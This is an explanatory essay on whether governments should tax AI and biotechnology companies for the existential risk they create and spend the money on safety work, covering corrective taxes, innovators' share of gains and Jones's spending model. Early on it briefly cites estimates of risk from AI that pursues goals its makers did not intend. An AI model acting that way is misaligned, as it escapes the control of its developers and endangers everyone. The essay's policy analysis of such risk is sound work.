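# Taxing High-Technology Businesses to Pay for Protection Against Existential Risk

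## What is the argument for such a tax?

Some technologies earn money for the companies that develop them but add a small chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. The usual examples are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of genetic material and organisms. A protection levy is a tax or fee on these companies that funds protective work, meaning research, testing, monitoring and preparation that make such a disaster less likely. The argument for the levy comes from the economics of pollution.

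An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse from which humanity could not recover. Europe recovered after the Black Death killed about a third of its people, but there could be no recovery from an engineered virus that killed everyone. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, started from this difference in his Giblin Lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. Ord attributes roughly 10 percentage points of that to AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and 3 to engineered pandemics. These estimates are judgements that nobody can check against a track record, but Ord is not alone in making them. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh also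 cites, the median respondent gave extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded.

### Externalities, corrective taxes and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people not party to it and isn't reflected in the activity's price. In 2007, badly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, home to animal-disease laboratories. According to *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), governments bore the cost of slaughtering livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers faced higher food prices. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent.

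A corrective tax charges companies for the harm they do to others. The standard example is a tax on carbon dioxide. Most companies will never pay for the warming their emissions cause, and a commentary in Project Syndicate observes that the problem is who pays, not when. If one more tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm to other people, a company taxed $100 a tonne will cut emissions wherever that costs less than $100 a tonne and keep emitting where it costs more. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou. Even *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, a blog post against taxing the computing power that AI runs on, accepts that a government should tax a harmful activity at its marginal external cost, the harm that one more unit does to others. The post objects that computing may also benefit outsiders, which by the same rule would call for a subsidy.

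The other half of the proposal relies on the idea of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A telescope that spots an incoming asteroid protects people in every country, so each country has a reason to let another country buy it. In the early 2000s, NASA spent about $3.9 million a year on cataloguing nearby asteroids and comets, and the whole world spent only slightly more, according to Stone's *Anti-Prognostication* (2005).

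### A project that pays its developer and costs the world

Suppose a company has a project that will earn it $10 billion but adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive.

To compare the two, one needs a money value for a small risk of death. Economists infer it from what people will pay to reduce such risks. If people will each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the "value of a statistical life" is a thousand times that, or $10 million. Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), gives about $10 million as the figure that US policymakers use. The expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is then:

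8.2 billion people × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $82 billion

So the project does $82 billion of expected harm to earn $10 billion. The company still comes out ahead, because its own expected losses are too small to change its decision. If 10,000 people own or work for the company, their share of the expected harm is $100,000. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it adds an expected loss of $1 million.

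A corrective tax of $82 billion would. The company would drop the project, or look for a safer way to do it. If its engineers could cut the risk to one in ten million, the tax would fall to $8.2 billion and the project would clear $1.8 billion, so the company would willingly pay anything up to $1.8 billion for the safeguards. Without the tax, those same safeguards would earn it almost nothing. (AI researchers use the similar phrase "safety tax" for something else. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) it means the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent system that is not. That is a cost of being careful, whereas a corrective tax is a charge for the risk that remains.)

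The $82 billion is much less certain than it looks. It uses an American value of life for a world that is mostly poorer than America, and it assumes a one-in-a-million risk that nobody could measure. The $10 billion leaves out whatever the project is worth to customers, and including that could reverse the conclusion. Changing the value of life can reverse it too. Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion in *Catastrophe* (2004). Stone explains that Posner took six billion people, doubled the number as a rough allowance for future generations, and valued each life at only $50,000, on the theory that people care disproportionately little about very small risks. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $600 trillion comes to $600 million, so on Posner's figures the company should pay that amount and go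 ahead.

There are good reasons to reject the $50,000 value of life. The law professor Edward Parson, reviewing Posner's book in *The Big One* (2007), found none of the three arguments for it remotely persuasive. A constant value of life already implies that people will pay less to avoid a smaller risk, so the fact that they do is no reason to cut that value a hundredfold. Even so, two calculations that both look defensible differ by a factor of more than 130, and only one of them supports stopping the project.

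### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the case for a protection levy runs as follows.

1. Some companies profit from developing technologies that add a small chance of an existential catastrophe.
2. The companies keep the profits, while almost all of the added risk falls on other people, including people not yet born.
3. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore build more dangerous technology, and spend less on protection, than is good for society.
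4. A tax equal to the expected harm would make the company take that harm into account.
5. Protective work is a public good, so the market supplies too little of it and somebody has to pay for more.
6. Governments should therefore tax these companies and spend the money on protective work.

The second premise depends on how much of the gain innovators keep, which is an empirical question. The argument does not depend on counting unborn people, because the $82 billion covers only people who are alive now. Including future generations would raise the figure, but philosophers disagree about whether extinction wrongs those who would otherwise have existed. On what Leigh calls a strict person-affecting view, nobody can be harmed by never coming into existence.

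The third premise is the standard prediction of economic theory. Farquhar and colleagues state it for laboratories: where the people who decide on an activity do not bear its risks, they will take more risk than is socially optimal. The people who run AI companies do bear the risk of extinction, since they would die with everyone else, whereas a factory owner can live upstream of the pollution. Even so, the risk may not stop them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI with general human-level abilities, in which the downside falls equally on all the racers. In the model, a greater risk of catastrophe does not halt the race. This may be because a company that believes its rivals will continue regardless does not escape the danger by dropping out and only gives up the prize. A tax changes that comparison, because a company that stays out does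 not owe it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both face a chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Under some conditions, the leader gets a certain distance ahead and then pauses, purely out of self-interest, until safety or its rival catches up. According to the paper, if the firms also counted the losses to society, restraint would be easier to sustain, and both would race at full speed in fewer circumstances. A corrective tax aims for the same effect, but it would not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into discounting (a preference for gains that come sooner), the hazard imposed on others, and the contest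 for the prize itself. A tax equal to the expected harm would put a price on the hazard but leave impatience and rivalry in place.

Conscience also offers some hope that researchers will be careful, but only up to a point. The 80,000 Hours podcast, produced by a careers-advice organisation, argues that a researcher whose laboratory accident killed five people would feel extremely bad. If the accident killed 500 million, the researcher would feel worse, but could not feel 100 million times worse, and so will not take care in proportion to what is at stake.

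The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. It also notes that several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on how well these work over time. The third premise is that companies still do too little. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) put spending on AI safety at close to zero per cent of world output and call the shortfall "colossal".

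### Pricing the risk and paying for protection

The conclusion combines two policies that could be adopted separately. The first changes companies' decisions by making them bear the cost of the risk, and it would work just as well if the government returned all the revenue to citizens in equal payments. The second raises money for protective work, but the laboratories and monitoring stations would do as much good if income tax or VAT funded them.

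The right tax depends on how much harm a project threatens, while the right budget for protection depends on how much safety the next dollar buys. In the running example, a tax of $82 billion stops the project, as a corrective tax should in this case, and so raises nothing. If the company redesigns the project and pays $8.2 billion, there is money to spend, but no reason to suppose that this is the right amount to spend on protection. A government that set the tax rate to meet a budget might choose one far too low to change what any company does.

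*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) similarly separates three purposes of an AI tax: correcting harmful activity, redistributing costs and gains that fall unevenly, and funding the government's capacity to oversee the industry. Faivre and Cen argue that the purpose should determine what is taxed. A protection levy has elements of the first and third purposes, and its defenders need a further reason why the companies that create the risk should fund the protection. One possible reason is fairness, on the principle that the polluter pays.

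### Leigh's model of capability and defence

The Giblin Lecture contains the clearest short account of why a market would get this wrong. Leigh begins with a standard formula for social welfare, with one term added:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the well-being it produces, and the discount rate ρ determines how much less later benefits count. E denotes an expected value, an average over possible outcomes. The added term S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or depression lowers c_t temporarily, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, which removes all later well-being from the sum.

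Leigh next treats the probability of extinction (p) as depending on the stock of potentially dangerous capability (A) and the stock of defensive capacity (D). More A raises p and more D lowers it, so the danger grows when A outpaces D. In AI, A includes more powerful and more autonomous models, and D includes safety research and the monitoring of systems in use. In biology, A includes cheaper DNA synthesis and easier pathogen design, while D includes rapid diagnostics and vaccine methods that scientists can adapt quickly to a new disease.

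Mitigation, M, is any effort to reduce the risk, and it can work through either stock:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first product is the risk avoided by holding back dangerous capability, and the second is the risk avoided by building up defences. Both are negative, so mitigation lowers p in both ways. The formula happens to fit a protection levy closely, because the price the levy puts on risk acts through A and the money it raises acts through D.

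Companies have strong reasons to build A, because capability brings them profit or strategic advantage, but weaker reasons to build D, because much of the benefit of a good defence goes to their rivals and to future generations. Leigh writes this as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal social benefit of mitigation (what society gains from a little more of it) exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever pays for it.

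The lecture gives five causes of this gap. Unborn people cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Countries can free-ride on each other's precautions. Innovators are paid more for capability than for defence. Uncertainty may lead policymakers to underestimate the risk. Politicians get little credit for disasters that never happen. A levy on companies directly addresses only the skewed rewards for innovation. Free-riding between countries and the lack of political credit for prevention are failures of governments, which would also have to impose the levy.

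Leigh does not propose such a tax. The lecture's stated aim is "not to advocate a single policy", and it ends with priorities for policymakers and economists, such as asking how any new technology affects the risk of extinction. A tax would suit the problem the lecture describes, but other remedies might too.

### Where the idea came from

No single person seems to have originated the protection levy. Its parts appeared separately over about twenty years.

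Posner's *Catastrophe* is an early attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis to several extinction-scale risks together. The chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* opens by claiming that rapid advances in science and technology are increasing the danger, but Posner proposed a different remedy for each risk rather than a single tax on technology companies. According to Parson, these were public spending on telescopes against asteroids, limits on hazardous physics experiments, and tighter security and restrictions on research against bioterrorism. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a hostile review that adds a "science court" of experts to vet dangerous government projects. The one substantial tax in Parson's account is on greenhouse-gas emissions. Posner reasoned that companies could not cut emissions much in the short run, so the tax would distort the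 economy little at first while giving them a strong incentive to invent cleaner technology. Posner proposed no remedy for superintelligent machines because Posner thought the threat needed decades more of scientific progress. Stone notes that Posner offered the proposals as hypotheticals for discussion, not as a programme for immediate action.

The argument was extended from emissions to research during a dispute over "gain-of-function" experiments, which had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed adding an independent estimate of the expected damage to the cost of each research project. A laboratory would either buy liability insurance or pay the expected cost to a central authority. The approach was intended to extend to other risky technologies. Raising revenue was hardly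 a purpose of the charge. The paper left open who should receive the money, and it recommended that governments raise research budgets so that the life sciences as a whole would not shrink. The proposal was also aimed at grant-funded laboratories, not companies.

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good with limited resources, have raised similar ideas. In a 2022 question, *Is there any research on internalizing x-risks or global catastrophic risks*, one user credited carbon pricing with making climate policy more tractable and asked whether the same approach could work for other catastrophic risks. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo's paper "Incentives for the Long-Term(ist)" argues that the price of an activity or product should include the best estimate of its long-term costs. In a forum comment, *Could we have catastrophic risk insurance?*,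 a commenter proposed taxing nuclear weapons, or inputs such as nuclear fuel, and spending the proceeds on peace efforts.

For AI, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) offered the formula T = RM, in which T is the tax, R is an AI system's revenue, and M is its degree of misalignment with what humanity wants, from 0 (perfectly aligned) to 1 (perfectly misaligned). The tax would therefore range from nothing to all of the system's revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to existential risk, because a system that earns little could still be very dangerous.

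*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee that would both put a price on the risk and help pay for safety research. Developers would pay the government for each training run above a set amount of computing power, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Trout presents this as government insurance and notes that it can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. Developers would put some of their own money into the safety projects they thought most useful, and the government would add to each project's funding using a formula that favours projects with many separate backers. Research that reduced the risk would also reduce the fee.

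## Do technology companies keep the gains while others bear the risk?

The case for a protection levy assumes that technology companies keep the gains from dangerous work while other people bear the risk. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh says that firms and governments "capture much of the upside" and bear only a fraction of the downside. Economists have measured the upside of new technology in general and found that innovators capture rather little of it, but the claim about the downside holds up much better.

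### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits are the profits a company earns from innovating, above the normal return on capital.

Suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a tyre from $100 to $90. If the company can keep the process to itself, it can go on charging $100 and keep the extra $10 as profit. If rivals copy the process at once, competition pushes the price down to $90 and buyers get the whole $10. The share of a cost saving that goes to profits rather than lower prices therefore shows how much innovators keep.

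Nordhaus applied this reasoning to American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created. They kept around 7 per cent at first, and Nordhaus judged that this share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as others caught up. On an innovation worth $100 million a year, the innovator would get $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $750,000 in the eleventh. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, for instance, those payments come to 2.2 per cent of the innovation's total value.

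The 2.2 per cent figure is an average over half a century and a whole economy. A drug company with a strong patent keeps a larger share than a company whose idea rivals can copy quickly. Some productivity growth also comes from university research and from workers getting better at their jobs. No company could have kept those gains, so the share companies keep from their own inventions may be higher than 2.2 per cent. Even so, it would have to be more than 20 times higher for innovators to keep most of what they created.

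### Benefits that go to other companies

Besides buyers, other companies can gain from a company's research by learning things they can use, though they may also lose customers to that company. In a 2013 study, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these effects by measuring how close each pair of companies was in technology, based on their patents, and in the market, based on what they sold. Research by one company should help another that patents in the same fields but sells different products, and should hurt one that sells the same products but uses different technologies.

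They estimated that adding $100 to a company's stock of research raised annual output across the economy by $55, and the company's own output by about $21. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data on 1,985 companies up to 2015. They estimated a gain of $57.70 to society and $13.60 to the company, a ratio of about four to one. The calculation is rough because it treats all companies as alike in size and in their links to one another.

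In the formula that Lucking and colleagues use, about $10 of the $13.60 is business that the company takes from its rivals, and about $3.50 is new output from its own research. If the losses to rivals were large enough, companies would do too much research instead of too little, as in an arms race. But Lucking and colleagues find that the benefits to other companies are much larger than the losses to rivals, at least for the average American company that files patents.

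The Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2021) summarises a calculation by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that each dollar spent on American research returns about $5 to society, after adjusting for the delay between research and results. *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), Innovation Growth Lab's review of 32 papers, also concludes that social returns significantly exceed private ones.

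The studies differ on the size of the gap. In the figures from Lucking and colleagues, the company's gain is 24 per cent of society's, about ten times the share that Nordhaus found. Part of the difference arises because Lucking and colleagues count a company's extra output, some of which goes to its workers and customers, whereas Nordhaus counts only profit. The 24 per cent therefore overstates what the owners keep by an unknown amount.

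### The running example with everyone's gains included

In the running example, the company earns $10 billion and creates a one-in-a-million risk, with an expected harm of $82 billion. If the company's earnings are 2.2 per cent of the project's total value, that value is about $455 billion, of which $445 billion goes to other people. The project is then well worth having. Its expected harm would exceed its total value only if the added risk were above roughly 5.5 in a million.

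| Added risk of extinction | Expected harm | Total gain | Balance for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $8.2 billion | $455 billion | +$447 billion |
| 1 in a million | $82 billion | $455 billion | +$373 billion |
| 5.5 in a million | $451 billion | $455 billion | about zero |
| 10 in a million | $820 billion | $455 billion | −$365 billion |

The company earns its $10 billion in every row, so its profit gives no hint of whether the project is good for the world.

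Whether the project is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of the total gain that the company keeps. At a one-in-a-million risk, the total gain must exceed $82 billion, so the company's $10 billion must be less than about 12 per cent of it. The project is clearly worthwhile if the share is 2.2 per cent, as Nordhaus estimates, but not if it is 24 per cent, as Lucking and colleagues estimate, because the total gain would then be only $42 billion.

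An $82 billion tax still stops the project, because the company has only $10 billion to gain. That was the right result when the $10 billion was the only benefit counted. With $455 billion of benefits, stopping the project loses $373 billion of net value. A government that applied the corrective principle in full would charge the company $82 billion for the harm and pay it $445 billion for the benefits to others, a net subsidy of $363 billion. No government would do this, and none needs to, because the company is willing to go ahead for its $10 billion.

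But the benefits do not make the risk harmless. Whether to build something and how carefully to build it are separate decisions. If safeguards costing $1 billion would cut the risk to one in ten million, they would remove $73.8 billion of expected harm, and customers would still get the product. The company needs an incentive to buy the safeguards without abandoning the project.

One answer is to set the tax well below the full harm. Suppose the government charges a tenth of it. The project as it stands owes $8.2 billion and still clears $1.8 billion, so it goes ahead. The version with safeguards owes only $820 million, so the company would pay up to $7.4 billion to make the change. This incentive is much weaker than the full tax would give, and companies would skip some safeguards that are worth buying, but the $455 billion is not lost. The right tax rate depends on how much of the gain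 goes to outsiders, which varies by technology.

### What users gain from AI, and what developers earn

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) directly estimated the value of AI to its users. They asked 1,908 Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and calculated the value of access from the share who refused each amount. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 for the month. Multiplied by 12 months and 115 million users, that makes $172 billion a year. By comparison, consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *What is generative AI worth?* puts the American gain at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, although the average value had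 fallen slightly.

An earlier calculation by Collis found that American consumers received about 93 per cent of the gains from generative AI in 2024. They gained $97 billion, while the companies took in $7 billion in revenue. So the pattern Nordhaus found for older technologies seems to hold for AI too, at least for chatbots people use at home.

These figures call for caution because people answering a survey do not actually have to give anything up, and because the $14.2 billion leaves out sales to businesses, which have become very large. In *An update on AI's most important number*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They also cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June.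 That is almost as much as American consumers gain, but it comes from customers all over the world, and businesses that buy AI presumably gain something beyond what they pay. Without a measure of that gain, the split for the whole industry is unknown.

A company can also have high revenue without making a profit. According to Sacra, an investor research firm, Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding pay in shares and some charitable donations, its operating margin would have been 15 per cent, so part of the gain is going to staff. A great deal also goes to suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity.

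For AI, the argument's first premise, that companies profit from dangerous technologies, is therefore partly a forecast. Investors believe the forecast. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) gives values of about $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, which make sense only if large profits come later. Nordhaus's estimate that companies keep 2.2 per cent of the gains reflects decades in which rivals usually caught up within a few years. If one AI company pulled so far ahead that nobody could copy its systems, it might keep far more.

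The survey also measures the wrong thing for this purpose. It asks people about losing every AI tool they have, but the danger comes mainly from building new and more powerful systems. Someone who wants $124 to give up chatbots altogether might want only a few dollars to keep using last year's model instead of a new one. When a company proposes to train a more dangerous system, the benefit to weigh against the risk is what the new system adds, including any scientific discoveries it makes possible. Nielsen (2024) notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that sales of fairly harmless early systems help pay for later ones that may be far more dangerous.

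### Who bears the risk

Companies guard against some dangers without any tax. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to make aircraft safer. This incentive fails when the harm is spread across everyone instead of falling mainly on the customer, as happened with refrigerators. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer for the household but damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone, and it took decades of science and an international treaty to get rid of them.

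Much AI safety work is like replacing the ammonia. Customers dislike a chatbot that insults them or invents facts, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. That incentive may still be too weak. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, which build products on it. Competition pushes those companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of a safer model. An existential risk is more like the damage to the ozone layer, because choosing a safer product does not protect a customer from the danger posed by a competitor's.

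Founders would also die in a catastrophe, but this gives them only a weak reason to be careful. Suppose a founder owns a fifth of the company and so gains $2 billion from the project. At the usual $10 million value of a statistical life, a one-in-a-million chance of death is equivalent to losing $10. Even if the founder values their life at a thousand times the usual figure, the risk is equivalent to losing only $10,000.

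If the founder valued their own life at $10 billion, which is very high, self-interest would stop them only when the risk reached 20 per cent. The project stops being good for the world at a risk of 5.5 in a million, about 36,000 times smaller. The calculation exaggerates the gap somewhat, because another $2 billion means little to a billionaire and most people would refuse any sum to risk their life on a coin toss. The founders' own exposure should therefore prevent the most reckless gambles, but it gives little protection against a risk of one in a thousand, at which the expected harm to everyone else would far exceed the benefit.

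Founders also answer to investors and compete for customers. Nielsen accepts that people inside the companies want things to go well, but reports that many feel powerless to prevent harm to outsiders. Nielsen thinks the fastest-growing companies will come to dominate, whatever their founders intend. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that managers' incentives favour short-term revenue over long-term safety. It cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, the company's only group devoted to controlling AI more capable than humans.

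Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose at the money they have invested. If an accident killed two million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the harm would be $20 trillion. The owners of a company worth $1 trillion would lose at most $1 trillion, a twentieth of the harm. The cap makes no difference in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Share ownership matters more than the rule. If everyone on Earth owned an equal part of the company, the shareholders and the potential victims would be the same people, and they would want the company to count the whole $82 billion. Pension funds make ownership slightly more equal, but most people in the world own no shares in an AI company.

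Companies can also argue that stopping would achieve nothing because a competitor would soon do the same thing, but this argument reduces their credit for the benefits as well as their blame for the risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would carry out an identical project if the company did not. The company then adds only a tenth of the risk, or $8.2 billion of expected harm, and only a tenth of the benefit, or $45.5 billion, since customers would probably have got the product from somebody else. Its profit is still $10 billion, but the rival would have made most of that money.

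If two companies each argue that a rival would go ahead anyway, each can show that it adds very little risk, but together they still create all of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which pooled the judgements of 272 experts, calls this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that developers could escape it by cooperating on safety research. A tax on both companies would weaken the excuse, because the rival would owe it too, though a rival in another country might not.

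Some people make the stronger claim that a careful company makes the world safer by staying ahead of a careless one. That could be true, and a tax based on risk, unlike one based on profit, would allow for it because the careful company would pay less.

### Who ought to pay

If outsiders bear nearly all of the risk but also receive most of the benefit, two principles for deciding who should pay for protection lead to quite different taxes. One is that whoever causes a risk should pay for it, and the other is that whoever benefits should pay.

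The idea that whoever causes a risk should pay for it is familiar from pollution. It holds that nobody should endanger others without their consent and leave them to pay for the harm. In part of Ohio with many data centres, according to Faivre and Cen, an electricity company told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills, partly because of demand from those centres. The government could tax the data centres and repay the households, but after an extinction there would be nobody to repay. A company that creates such a risk therefore has to pay before any harm occurs, and the natural use for the money is to make the harm less likely. This is the best fairness argument for linking the tax to protective work.

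Experts seem to find the principle natural. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. But the principle implies charging companies for the risk they create, and profit measures that risk no better than revenue does. A tax on the profits of all high-technology businesses would charge a profitable maker of accounting software but not a company that loses money while training a very dangerous system.

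It is also unclear who counts as the cause. The developer builds the system, but chip companies supply it, customers finance it, and in some disasters a criminal would misuse it. Nielsen raises this as an objection to a tax on dangerous AI, since people who use AI for good purposes would pay for damage that bad actors do. The best reason to charge the developer is that it decides how much testing to do and when to release a system, so it is best placed to reduce the risk.

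The principle that those who benefit should pay leads to a different result. Suppose a government wants $1 billion for protective work and divides the bill in proportion to the gains in the running example. The company gets 2.2 per cent of the gains, so it pays $22 million and everyone else pays $978 million. When a technology benefits most of the population through lower prices, better medicine and new knowledge, the nearest practical way to charge those who benefit is general taxation, such as income tax or VAT. Protection is a public good and benefits even more people.

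General taxation would still match the gains from AI poorly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the median value of AI tools to users at about $11 a month, against an average of $124.50. The half of users who value the tools least therefore receive less than 5 per cent of the total gain. About 44 per cent of working-age American adults do not use the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that people with higher incomes do not value them much more than others do, so an income tax would not fall mainly on those who gain most. A tax on spending on AI services would come closer, but it would miss the many users who pay nothing.

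People who neither build nor use AI have the strongest complaint. They bear the same risk as everybody else, and under general taxation they would pay for protection against a technology that has given them little. Most of them live in countries that could not tax the developers. Their complaint supports charging the companies, but only if AI does give them little. They would also gain if it led to cheap medicines that reached everyone.

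The two principles are compatible if each applies to a different part of the proposal. The developer should pay any charge on risk, because the developer can reduce that risk. Taxpayers in general can fund protection, because almost all of them benefit from it. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a company that can raise its prices will pass some of the charge on to its customers, who receive most of the gains.

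## How much protection is worth buying, and how high would the tax be?

The right budget for protection and the right tax on each company can be far apart.

The government should spend more on protection until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. Suppose the first $5 billion of AI safety research would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, the next $5 billion would prevent $15 billion, and the next $5 billion would prevent only $2 billion. The government should then spend $10 billion. The tax depends instead on the expected harm from each project. If each training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) adds a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction, the tax on each run would be $8.2 billion, and 20 runs a year would raise $164 billion.

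That government would collect $164 billion, while $10 billion of protection would be worth buying. If the companies abandoned all 20 runs because of the tax, the government would collect nothing, but some of the research might still be worth paying for because existing systems or developers abroad could pose a risk. Successful research would also reduce revenue, because if it halved the risk of each run, the tax on each run should fall by half too.

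### Jones's estimate of the right spending

Charles Jones, whose paper supplied the $10 million value of life, has made the most direct attempt to calculate how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent and cut back so much on normal activity that the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 were also largely protecting themselves, whereas safety research is a public good, so the pandemic is better evidence of how much people value survival than of how much tax they would pay for it.

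The value people place on their lives supports the same conclusion. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones thinks spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate if the danger is 10 to 20 years away. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

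Jones's model deals with this by letting the risk depend on spending. A typical person has an income y, spends x of it on protection and consumes the rest, c. After a period of some years, humanity either dies out, with probability δ(x), or survives. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

where u(c) is the well-being from consumption now, V is the well-being from the rest of life, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending,

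u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the well-being gained from the better chance of survival which that dollar buys. This is the rule about the last dollar again, measured in well-being instead of money. Jones rearranges it as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on protection, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption. Average consumption in America is about $56,000 a year, so if the rest of a life is worth $10 million, v is around 180. With a 1 per cent risk and an η of only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 per cent, so the best level of spending is just under 1.8 per cent of GDP.

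For the full estimate, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction about ten years from now and gives no weight to people not yet born. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The figure drops to 8.3 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 per cent if the calculation includes a future population as large as today's.

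Since these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, or about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States. In 65 per cent of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, and in 33 per cent it was best to spend nothing.

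### When the best spending is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of eliminating all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, and anything above 1 means some spending is worthwhile. If money were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. The best spending would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

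This test shouldn't include the number of years, because spending for ten years instead of one multiplies both the benefit and the cost by about ten. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones appears to have counted only the extra benefit. With Jones's own inputs, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Without the factor of ten, the test gives 0.3 instead of 3, and the best level of spending on Jones's central assumptions is zero.

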